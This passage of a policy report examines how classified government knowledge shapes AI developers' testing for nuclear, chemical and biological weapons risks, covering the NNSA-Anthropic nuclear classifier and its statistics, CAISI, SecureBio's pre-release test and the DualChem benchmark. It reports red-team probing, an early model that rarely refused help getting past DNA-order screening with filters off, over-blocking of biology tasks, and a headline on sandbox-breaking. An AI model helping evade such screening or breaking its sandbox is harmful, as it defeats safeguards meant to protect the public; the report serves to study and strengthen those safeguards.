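The experiment is limited evidence, though, because it was a single attempt and nobody built the bomb. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of US physicists with PhDs. The designers saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the more powerful kind, without explosive testing. Frank also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. Part of that understanding is what historians call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up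 by working alongside those who have it. A language model learns mostly from what people have written down, so tacit knowledge may be its weakest area.

Afterwards, the government treated two facts as unclassified: that the designers had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. Nearly everything else was Restricted Data, including ideas the designers had come up with themselves. In the reports it has released, the Energy Department has blacked out most of the design, the conclusions about whether it was practicable, and the list of published works the designers had read. In correspondence on MuckRock, a website for public records requests, NNSA told one requester that it had located another document he wanted, but that declassifying it would take "quite a long time". It pointed him to the summary report instead.

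Some of the works on the missing reading list may be in AI developers' training data, but developers don't know which works they are, so they can't deliberately remove them or write a test around them. This suggests that the government's remaining advantage is largely judgement. It knows which published works matter, whether a finished design would work, and what went wrong in programmes that tried to build a weapon. A test that only checks whether a model repeats secrets also seems too narrow, since Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had no secrets to repeat and still produced a design that the government wanted to keep secret.

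The experiment's design work took about three person-years. Producing the plutonium would have required plants costing around $60 million at the prices of the time, several hundred staff, and about $10 million a year in running costs. A state that had to build all of this would save very little labour if an AI model did the design, since three person-years is 1% of one year's work for a staff of 300. Help with design would matter most to a small group that had stolen its material and had no physicists, because the design would be a large share of its remaining work.

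### Studying theft instead

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models, argues that developers can avoid the need for secret knowledge by studying the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities, a part of the problem that comes before weapons development. Its *Research Update* (2026) draws on workshops it held during 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there warned that it's hard to make progress on AI and nuclear risk without deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information.

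It focuses on two outcomes, the theft of material usable in a bomb and sabotage of a nuclear facility that causes a severe release of radiation. It then names three ways AI might help an attacker. A model could piece together public information to find a facility's weak points, help plan and refine an attack, or produce convincing deceptions aimed at staff. The Forum calls these preliminary and notes that none is specific to nuclear targets.

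A good argument for this approach is that access to high-quality nuclear material is the main obstacle for a would-be bomb maker, as both the Forum and the National Security Archive say. Developers also already measure the relevant capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, for other reasons.

However, the approach leaves out the weapon itself. A group needs both the material and a working device to cause a nuclear explosion, so the overall chance is the chance of getting the material multiplied by the chance of then building a device. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material and a 1 in 10 chance of then building a device, which makes 1 in 10,000 overall. If a model raised the chance of building a device to 1 in 2, the overall risk would rise fivefold, even though the material was as hard to steal as before. The difficulty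 of getting the material is a reason to think the total risk is low, but it doesn't show that help with design would make no difference. The groups that might steal material would gain most from such help.

The focus on civilian sites also leaves out states that make their own nuclear material. A developer that followed only the Forum's approach would not learn whether its model could help a government that has a reactor and is interested in building a bomb.

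The approach doesn't really escape secrecy either. The Forum reports that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and likely attackers at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified, and that without it developers can struggle to design good tests or set meaningful thresholds. Developers face the same difficulties with weapons. The Forum hopes to design tests that need no classified information and to have nuclear security experts describe credible threats without the sensitive details. That seems worth trying, and it would help companies that have no arrangement with NNSA. But someone with access to the secret details would still have to confirm that the simplified threats resemble the real ones.

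### New computers, and other developers

NNSA is now better equipped to work with secret data and commercial technology. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, set up with AWS, that can process Restricted Data classified as Secret. The new element was an agency-wide authorisation for this type of data. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* describes the system as the agency's first cloud, but MeriTalk had earlier reported that NNSA was launching its fifth and that many were classified.

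This matters for the Claude tests because a Top Secret environment isn't automatically approved for Restricted Data. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether NNSA loaded any weapons data alongside Claude or relied on what its experts knew. In a cloud approved for Restricted Data, the agency could in principle automatically compare each new model's answers with real design records. It's unclear whether it will. NNSA lists product development, engineering, simulation and data analysis as uses for the cloud, as well as its work on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. It doesn't mention testing commercial models for nuclear hazards.

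The list shows how NNSA's interests are changing. The agency has asked AI developers for ideas on building and running models on classified systems, and wanted replies by January 2026. Its weapons office has also funded a trial of AI in a classified cloud, with $10 million for AWS, according to FedScoop. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said at an AWS event that the government "can no longer set the pace" on AI and has to keep up with industry.

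NNSA is therefore becoming a customer of the industry whose products it tests. It still has the same interest in keeping unauthorized people from obtaining a nuclear weapon, but it may be more reluctant to confront a supplier, and the specialists who could test models may be busy using them instead.

In January 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI would give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models. One of its reasoning models was to run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Some of the work was to support a programme on securing nuclear weapons and materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances, which Anthropic doesn't mention its staff having, would help the laboratories use the models well by reviewing proposed uses and advising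 on safety. The laboratories would be OpenAI's customers, but Engadget doesn't report that they would test how much its models could help an outsider build a weapon.

A developer without a partnership like Anthropic's can still write a test of nuclear knowledge from textbooks and published papers. A low score is fairly reassuring, provided the testers have brought out the model's full ability, because a model that can't do ordinary nuclear engineering probably can't design a bomb. A high score is much harder to interpret, because the company doesn't have the classified information it would need to check whether the model can also work out the steps that remain secret. As models improve, more of them will get high scores, so unclassified tests will become less useful as the question becomes more pressing.

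Anthropic presents its partnership as a blueprint that any developer could follow, but it names no other company whose models NNSA has tested. NNSA may have tested others without a public announcement. Zhang and Henderson think informal talks with the government might work for a handful of large companies, but smaller ones will need a clear process as their models improve. The need is greatest for developers that let anyone download their weights. They can't recall a model if weapons information turns up in it later, so the classified test has to happen before release.

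## Turning classified findings into a filter that uncleared engineers can build

NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which reveals less than graded answers would because an engineer can learn that a question is worrying without learning its answer. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, announced in August 2025, that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and benign.

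### How the list became a classifier

Anthropic doesn't give the list's formal status. Since the company's team could read it, it may be controlled unclassified information.

NNSA and Anthropic each had information the other needed to test the classifier, but neither could share all of it. NNSA had to keep secret some of the reasons the warning signs mattered, and Anthropic had to protect the data in its users' conversations. They therefore tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the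 process.

NNSA's checks matter because an engineer who has the list without the reasons behind it has little basis for judging borderline cases. She knows that a certain kind of question is a warning sign, but not whether a slightly different one is worse or harmless. NNSA's specialists can tell her without explaining why.

However, NNSA was checking artificial prompts based on its own examples, so the test shows how well the classifier follows the list. It is much weaker evidence that the list covers what someone who wanted a bomb would type. The list could also go out of date, since it came from a year of tests on early Claude models, and a more capable model might help in ways those testers never saw.

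### What the figures measure

Anthropic published three percentages from the synthetic test and a general description of how the classifier performed in use.

| Result | Figure | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 96.2% | All the synthetic prompts |
| Detection rate | 94.8% | The concerning synthetic prompts |
| False alarms | None | The benign synthetic prompts |
| Performance in use | Described as good, with no rates | An unstated percentage of Claude traffic |

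The overall accuracy made the headlines, but it is the least useful of the three percentages because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. In real traffic, almost every conversation is harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9% accurate.

The percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no other errors, and those misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). In a set of 300, that would be about 219 concerning prompts, 11 of which the classifier missed, and only about 81 benign ones.

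So the finding of no false alarms probably rests on about 80 prompts, which is too few to reveal a rare error. If the true false alarm rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* benign prompts is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Even with 150 benign prompts, a classifier with a 2% false alarm rate would raise no false alarms about one time in twenty, so 2% is roughly the upper limit on the rate at the usual 95% confidence level. With 81 prompts, that limit rises to about 3.7%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

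The detection rate estimate is more precise because it is based on more prompts. By the same 95% standard, the true rate would be between about 91% and 97%.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent evidence. Prompts that Anthropic generated from the same few examples will resemble one another, so 300 of them contain less information than 300 unrelated conversations. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds. Unless Anthropic wrote new prompts for the final round, the classifier may have done well partly because Anthropic had fitted it to the earlier ones. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but not whether they were the same prompts.

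This is still a promising result for a first test, which Anthropic calls preliminary. But it can't show how well the classifier will perform on millions of ordinary conversations.

### One conversation in a million

Dangerous nuclear conversations are presumably very rare, so even a small false alarm rate is a serious problem. Suppose that one conversation in a million is concerning, and that the classifier catches 95% of concerning conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the published test couldn't rule out a false alarm rate several times higher. Out of a million conversations, the classifier would raise about one true alert and 1,000 false ones, so an alert picked at random would have about a 1 in 1,050 chance of being real.

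In this example, false alarms cause far more work than misses. Axios reported that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected this to 5.2% of harmful conversations labelled as benign. If the first version had been right, a million conversations would have produced about 52,000 false alerts. Under the corrected version, the classifier would miss one harmful conversation in about every 19 million conversations of all kinds.

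A developer can reduce false alerts by adding a step before or after the classifier. The table compares some options. Its numbers are again invented, except for the 3.7%, which is the limit calculated above.

| Arrangement | True alerts per million conversations | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, 0.1% false alarms | 0.95 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Topic filter, then classifier with 0.1% false alarms | 0.95 | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
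| Topic filter, then classifier with 3.7% false alarms | 0.95 | 37 | 1 in 40 |
| Classifier with 0.1% false alarms, then a review that dismisses 99% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | 0.90 | 10 | 1 in 12 |

The topic filter is a first step that takes little compute and passes on only the conversations about nuclear matters, say 1,000 in a million, including the concerning one. This would help a lot if the classifier often raised false alarms on recipes and tax questions, but it seems more likely that nearly all its false alarms are on nuclear conversations, which the filter doesn't remove. The reliability of an alert then depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags a harmless nuclear conversation. Anthropic's benign prompts were presumably of this kind, but about 80 of them are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 3.7%, so on the published evidence an alert could be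 right half the time or one time in forty.

Human review also helps, but it takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take about 83 hours. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers who dismiss hundreds of alerts in a row may also stop reading carefully before they reach a genuine one.

Any reviewer can see that a conversation is about the news, but judging a borderline technical conversation may require the knowledge that NNSA withheld. Anthropic doesn't say whether it can send NNSA a real conversation when its own staff can't decide. If it can't, secrecy makes it hard to review conversations for the same reason it made it hard to build the filter.

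### What happened on real conversations

Anthropic calls the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards and runs it on only part of Claude's traffic, which limits how much it can catch. For example, if it checked a random tenth of conversations, even a perfect classifier would find only about 10% of the concerning ones. Anthropic says the classifier monitors conversations but doesn't say whether a flag stops Claude from answering.

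The classifier's perfect false alarm score didn't last. Anthropic reports that when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic used a further step, which it calls hierarchical summarization, to review several flagged conversations together, and this correctly identified them as harmless. That result is reassuring about the combined system, but the episode also shows that false alarms can arrive in clusters, because one news story can prompt many people to ask similar questions in the same week.

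The only correct detections Anthropic describes came from its own red teamers, who were typing deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a useful blind test because the prompts didn't come from the set Anthropic had used to develop the classifier. But the red teamers weren't trying to get past a filter they didn't know about, so the test was probably easier than a determined attack would be. Anthropic doesn't report catching a real user who wanted a weapon, which could mean that nobody tried or that the classifier missed them.

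### Does Claude know anything worth protecting?

Heidy Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In a WIRED passage that appears in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she raises a more basic objection, calling Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

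She is right that a clean result from such a model would prove little about the safeguards. If nobody can get a secret out of Claude, the safeguards may be working, or Claude may not have the secret. The accuracy figures don't settle which, because they measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help with a weapon. NNSA may have learned which is true during its year of testing, but the public doesn't know.

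Her argument is weaker where it assumes that a model needs secrets in its training data to be dangerous. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no secrets to work from, and the government still classified their design. Zhang and Henderson give another example from 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used only public information to design a nuclear weapon on paper, and the government classified his work too. Neither case produced a working bomb, but both show that people can combine public facts into something the government wants to keep secret, and a language model might be able to do the same.

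The classifier could also be useful even if Claude knew nothing dangerous, because people who ask for help with a bomb are worth noticing even if the model can't help them. In that case, it would serve to identify dangerous people rather than to guard against the model's knowledge. Anthropic's case for the classifier is mainly precautionary. The company says that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. This is a good reason to build the filter early, but it doesn't establish that Claude needs it now.

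The classifier may also be built to detect the wrong kind of conversation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) points out that it can be hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, and suggests that strengthening nuclear sites may deserve more attention than AI capabilities do. A classifier for weapons development could easily miss someone planning a theft, because questions about breaking into a nuclear site may look much like questions about breaking into any other secure site.

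### Whether other developers have adopted it

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It isn't clear whether any has. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard and names no company that uses Anthropic's. The Forum's page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says members aim to develop a shared understanding of safeguards, but doesn't report that anyone has adopted Anthropic's classifier.

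This isn't strong evidence that nobody has, because the Forum releases material on nuclear threats only after expert review, and a company might reasonably prefer not to publicize its filters.

The word "easily" also seems optimistic. Under Anthropic's blueprint, other developers would build similar safeguards in partnership with NNSA, so they would first need the agency's time and trust. If the list is controlled information, Anthropic may not be free to share it. And a developer that lets people download its model can't make them run a filter alongside it.

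A developer with closer ties to NNSA doesn't necessarily use the list. OpenAI's models were running at Los Alamos by late August 2025, according to NNSA (2025), but they were there for national security research.

Amazon, by comparison, changed its filters on the basis of private research. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the contractor Nemesys Insights, with nearly 800 participants, which found that Amazon's model gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The contractor judged that the model was still below Amazon's overall threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but Amazon strengthened its filters and its monitoring of the relevant topics anyway. The account of these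 tests doesn't mention NNSA.

So a developer can find a weakness and improve a filter without classified help. That is probably easier for radiological attacks than for nuclear weapons, where the government has kept far more of the design knowledge secret.

### A say over conversations, not models

NNSA clearly influenced one of Anthropic's safeguards, a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. NNSA's list determined what the classifier should look for, and its feedback changed how the classifier sorted individual prompts. But the classifier does not assess whether a model is dangerous, and there is no public sign that NNSA changed any of Anthropic's capability thresholds or delayed a model that had crossed one.

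Anthropic also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argued that the company's protections against weapons misuse met the standard in its own policy. Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier three months later, as an experiment, so it probably didn't need the classifier to meet that standard. Nothing public suggests that NNSA could object if Anthropic narrowed the classifier or switched it off.

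NNSA doesn't claim more than this in its published plans. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget request, lists among its priorities keeping experts who can evaluate frontier models' knowledge of nuclear and radiological matters "at appropriate classification levels". These experts would give the government a continuing source of findings, even though the 2024 order to test is no longer in effect. But the findings wouldn't by themselves determine what happens to a model.

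The arrangement may have worked because NNSA's role was limited. NNSA could improve the filter without publishing its reasons or winning an argument about whether to release a model, and Anthropic could accept the advice without giving up much. A threshold decision would be harder for both. If NNSA said that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic would want to know why, and a list of warning signs wouldn't be enough to explain it.

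## Testing for help with chemical and biological weapons

A developer that wants to know whether its model can help with a nuclear weapon has to ask the government. For chemical and biological weapons, it can also read most of the science in open journals and hire people from universities and drug companies who can tell whether an experiment would work. Governments still know some things that these people don't, but they have less to add than they do for nuclear weapons, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer's tests drew on government knowledge.

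### What developers can learn without the government

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, partly by having teams of experts work with it on two research scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

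The model saved experts a lot of time on plans that the graders thought were unlikely to work. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Thezvi thinks the decision seems reasonable but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed it.

OpenAI can get some of the benefits of secret information without a government. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the chance that the result will support a given hypothesis. It can't have memorised the answers, because they have never been public. Twenty-one results are too few for a precise score, but OpenAI could collect more, and nobody would need a security clearance.

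Another test that Turner describes shows a limit of this approach. Sequitur Research, a private company, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out a simulated laboratory project that involved changing the DNA of three harmless organisms. Using harmless organisms is sensible, but someone then has to judge whether success with them would carry over to a dangerous one, and a person who has worked with the dangerous organism can judge that better.

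Tests done on a computer also don't measure hands-on skill. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests and training data, worked with SecureBio and two universities on a study of people without biology training. Those who used AI models did consistently better on biosecurity tasks than those who could only search the internet, and on several tests they beat trained experts. But they did all of these tasks on a computer, and someone who can choose the right procedure on a screen may still ruin the experiment in the lab.

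Biology students learn laboratory skills at ordinary universities, whereas people learn the equivalent nuclear skills mostly inside weapons programmes. An AI developer can therefore hire people with laboratory skills, or watch beginners attempt a harmless procedure with a model's help. A government has no special advantage in running that sort of trial.

### What governments still know

The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a much larger one after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. These programmes had to solve problems civilian biologists rarely face, especially how to produce an agent in quantity and spread it. Their records show which ideas failed and why. A university virologist could grade a model's laboratory advice accurately and still have little idea whether the later steps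 would work.

The American records predate genetic engineering, though, so they should help most with known weapons and least with new ones. This limits how much they can change today's threshold decisions. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI has likewise placed GPT-6.2 at "High" for biology and chemistry. A government finding that confirmed either judgement might still show which safeguards matter most.

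The open decisions concern novel weapons and OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of tests for that level in biology. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models made small gains on those tests but did slightly worse on the tests for "High". He doubts that they deserve the "Critical" designation but isn't sure. Governments may have recent intelligence or defensive research that would help settle the question, though their old programmes probably wouldn't.

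Governments also know more about who is trying to build such weapons, but developers have some threat information of their own. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". An intelligence agency might never have seen those conversations, and Anthropic might not know what else the same people were buying or who employed them. Each side therefore needs the other's information to identify who is trying to build these weapons, whereas in the nuclear partnership most of the hazard knowledge came from the government.

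Governments run laboratories, such as the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, that handle dangerous agents. Their scientists can check some claims by experiment, which an AI company generally can't do legally or safely. When two outside experts disagree about a model's answer, these scientists can help settle it.

### How the US government tests models

The October 2024 memorandum assigned the testing of AI models for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, and for chemical and biological risks to the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute was to test at least two models for several dangers, including whether they could speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. It was part of a civilian standards body and had no weapons records of its own, so it had to borrow expertise from other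 agencies.

The centre got access to models through voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had renegotiated the first two agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST doesn't say how many involved chemistry or biology. An evaluation could be a month of work by virologists or a quick run of an automated test, so the total is weak evidence of how closely anyone examined the weapons risks.

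The centre's access to models sounds good. Developers frequently give it models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST, and it can test models before and after release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the three newer partners' models will be tested in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. In a classified environment, testers could compare a model's answers with secret records, provided an agency brings the records and people who understand them.

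The TRAINS Taskforce is supposed to supply those people. It began in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists chemical and biological security among the taskforce's subjects and says members will jointly develop tests, assess risks and red team models. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

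Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, joined the taskforce at the start (PNNL, 2024). Their membership doesn't show how much work each one does. A toxicologist who gives the taskforce one afternoon a month could review a list of questions, but probably couldn't spend a week trying to get a dangerous answer out of a new model. NIST doesn't say how many specialists take part in a typical test, or for how long.

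The government can also lose the people who connect the two kinds of knowledge. Steph Guerra, a biologist now at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the federal government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security risks while working at NIST. Her experience is still useful at RAND, but a small centre that depends on borrowed specialists can't easily replace someone who knows how to run the tests.

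This arrangement gives the centre no power to stop a release. The agreements are voluntary, and their stated aims include improving products and helping the government understand international competition in AI. A tester with those aims has some reason to want American models to do well. This is less worrying for biological weapons than for cyber attacks, but it could still affect how much delay the centre thinks a doubtful result justifies.

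### Whether government findings have changed anything

NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", so government findings have probably changed some safeguards. NIST doesn't say which ones, or whether any concerned chemistry or biology.

Recent accounts of new models don't fill the gap. Anthropic says in its card for Mythos 5.1 that outside evaluators test versions with and without safeguards, and that their findings inform its decisions on risk and release. The card's contents page lists external testing under autonomy and cyber, but not under chemical and biological risks. Anthropic says in its summary of the Opus 5.5 card that outside testing supported its conclusions on a different danger, the automation of AI research.

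Several of these accounts mention UK AISI, but for tests on subjects other than chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (how well people can spot misbehaviour by watching the model). Anthropic credits the institute with cyber tests of Claude Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, and mentions this in connection with the risk of unsafe behaviour by the model.

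When a public document reports no findings on weapons, a reader can't tell whether the government agency found a grave problem, found none, or never ran the test. An agency would want to keep a serious finding about a pathogen out of such a document.

A private tester has been much more open. SecureBio, which also helps Anthropic with some of its tests, examined GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI in autumn 2026 and published the dates:

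| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It delivers its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The main problem was that, with the separate biology filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help getting past the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that the released product has these filters as well as a model trained to refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a backup and probably made little difference to what an ordinary user would have seen.

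SecureBio therefore changed a safeguard in a week without any power over the release and apparently without using classified information. It needed a version of the model with the filters switched off and enough time before the launch. CAISI often gets such a version and can get enough time. The finding didn't affect the threshold, since SecureBio saw no clear jump in the model's biological abilities and OpenAI already treated the model as "High".

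Not every change to a safeguard gets this kind of scrutiny. Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes blocked biology requests to the older Opus 5. Help Net Security reports that it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. That would be true if the requests it no longer blocks are all harmless. Someone with good hazard knowledge could check by reading a sample of the requests that the old filter blocked and the new one allows. This would be a fairly small job for a government laboratory, which wouldn't have to publish anything secret.

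In autumn 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes as the first of its kind. The lab is meant to speed up medical research with AI and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

If the companies provide the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's funding. The lab could still do excellent research and may get better access to models because of its partners. But if it has to tell a partner that a model is too dangerous to release, it will be criticising a major funder. The lab would be a more convincing check on the companies if the government alone paid for the safety testing staff.

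### DualChem, a public result from a private test

DualChem is the clearest public example of government experts helping to build a weapons-related test. Scale AI released its results on 28 October 2026, about 20 months after signing a research agreement with the centre. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy head, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Government specialists also helped decide what the test should cover and how to categorise its questions.

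The test has 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions don't mention weapons, and each could come from a student with a failed experiment or from someone who intends harm. The test is meant to capture this ambiguity.

Scale tested more than 30 models, and Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports four main results:

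- The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%.
- People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without an AI model and about 48% with one.
- Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but usually answered it anyway.
- Models' ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

The second result is the most relevant to capability thresholds, because the participants were roughly the kind of people that CB-1 is about. Their score rose by half, or 16 percentage points, but with help they only matched the average model working alone and did much worse than the best one. They may have used an ordinary model, or used a good one badly, so the result could understate how much help the best model can give. It could also overstate that help if the people without AI weren't allowed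 to search the web, because a search engine might have provided some of the same help.

A 16-point gain is hard to translate into an effect on a real project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a person's chance of getting each step right is the same as the DualChem score. Without a model, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.32^10, or about 1 in 89,000. With a model, it is 0.48^10, or about 1 in 1,500. The model makes success nearly 60 times as likely, but failure is still almost certain.

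Real projects don't work like this, because people can repeat a step that failed and some steps are much harder than others. If nine steps are easy and the model gives no help with the tenth, the benefit is close to zero, however well the model scores on the other nine. An average over 600 questions doesn't show whether the model helps with the hard steps. Someone would have to identify which questions correspond to the steps that have stopped people in the past, and government records could be most useful for this.

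The account published so far says only that the government's experts helped set the scope and the categories, not that they rated how dangerous each question was. If chemists without weapons experience made those ratings, the models' weak agreement with the ratings is harder to interpret. It could mean that the models judge danger poorly, or that the chemists didn't know which procedures matter for a weapon.

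Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit, and that they didn't. That is a real weakness. But answering an ambiguous chemistry question is often right, since most people who ask are probably students or researchers. A model that refused all 600 questions would look very safe on this test but would be useless to a chemist.

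Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Fenkell says this makes the results more trustworthy, and that the government should analyse them and make the policy decisions. But DualChem has no official cut-off, so a model that scores 80% next year won't trigger any safeguard unless a developer or an agency decides that it should.

### When secret knowledge has been wrong

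Checking developers' thresholds against classified government knowledge assumes that this knowledge is accurate. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, and that most parts of it were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They also judged that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents, a claim that Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the United Nations in February 2003. After the invasion, inspectors found neither the plants nor any stocks of biological weapons.

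Much of the evidence for the mobile plants came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up. German intelligence had questioned him, but the American analysts who relied on his reports had not. Many officials had read and repeated his claims, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. A second model test that copies the first creates the same problem. In Curveball's case, secrecy made the problem harder to notice because few people could ask where the claim had come from.

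Secret suspicions have also turned out to be right. An anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The US government suspected a leak from a military site, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and a 1994 study showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the site on a single day. Yet Western governments had badly underestimated the size of the Soviet programme as a whole. They discovered much of it only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

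In 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Scientists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The international chemical weapons watchdog's own laboratories then analysed samples and confirmed the result. Porton Down's chief executive said publicly that his scientists had not established where the poison was made. The British government blamed Russia on the basis of intelligence as well as the laboratory evidence.

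These cases are famous, so they can't show how often secret judgements are right. Governments rarely publish the ordinary ones, and the error about Iraq came to light only because an invasion let inspectors look. But the cases suggest that it matters how an agency knows something. Porton Down's identification rested on a measurement that another laboratory could repeat, while the claim about Iraq relied on a man's word and on guesses about a hostile government's plans.

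Thresholds depend on both sorts of knowledge. A government laboratory may be able to test whether a model's answer would work, which makes that question closer to the Salisbury one. Judging how many groups want such a weapon, and how near they are to making one, is more like the Iraqi question. An agency that warns a developer about a model could at least say which sort of judgement it is relying on, since that alone would reveal very little about the secret evidence.

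## Who sets the threshold when the evidence is classified

Suppose a government laboratory concludes, from evidence it can't publish, that a new model would help someone build a weapon. The government can advise the developer and let it decide what to do, set the threshold itself, or order the developer to restrict the model. Different parts of the US government did each of these between 2024 and 2026. The three approaches differ greatly in how well they meet the five conditions for a counterweight.

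| Condition | Advising (NNSA, CAISI) | Setting the threshold (NSA) | Ordering a restriction (Commerce Department) |
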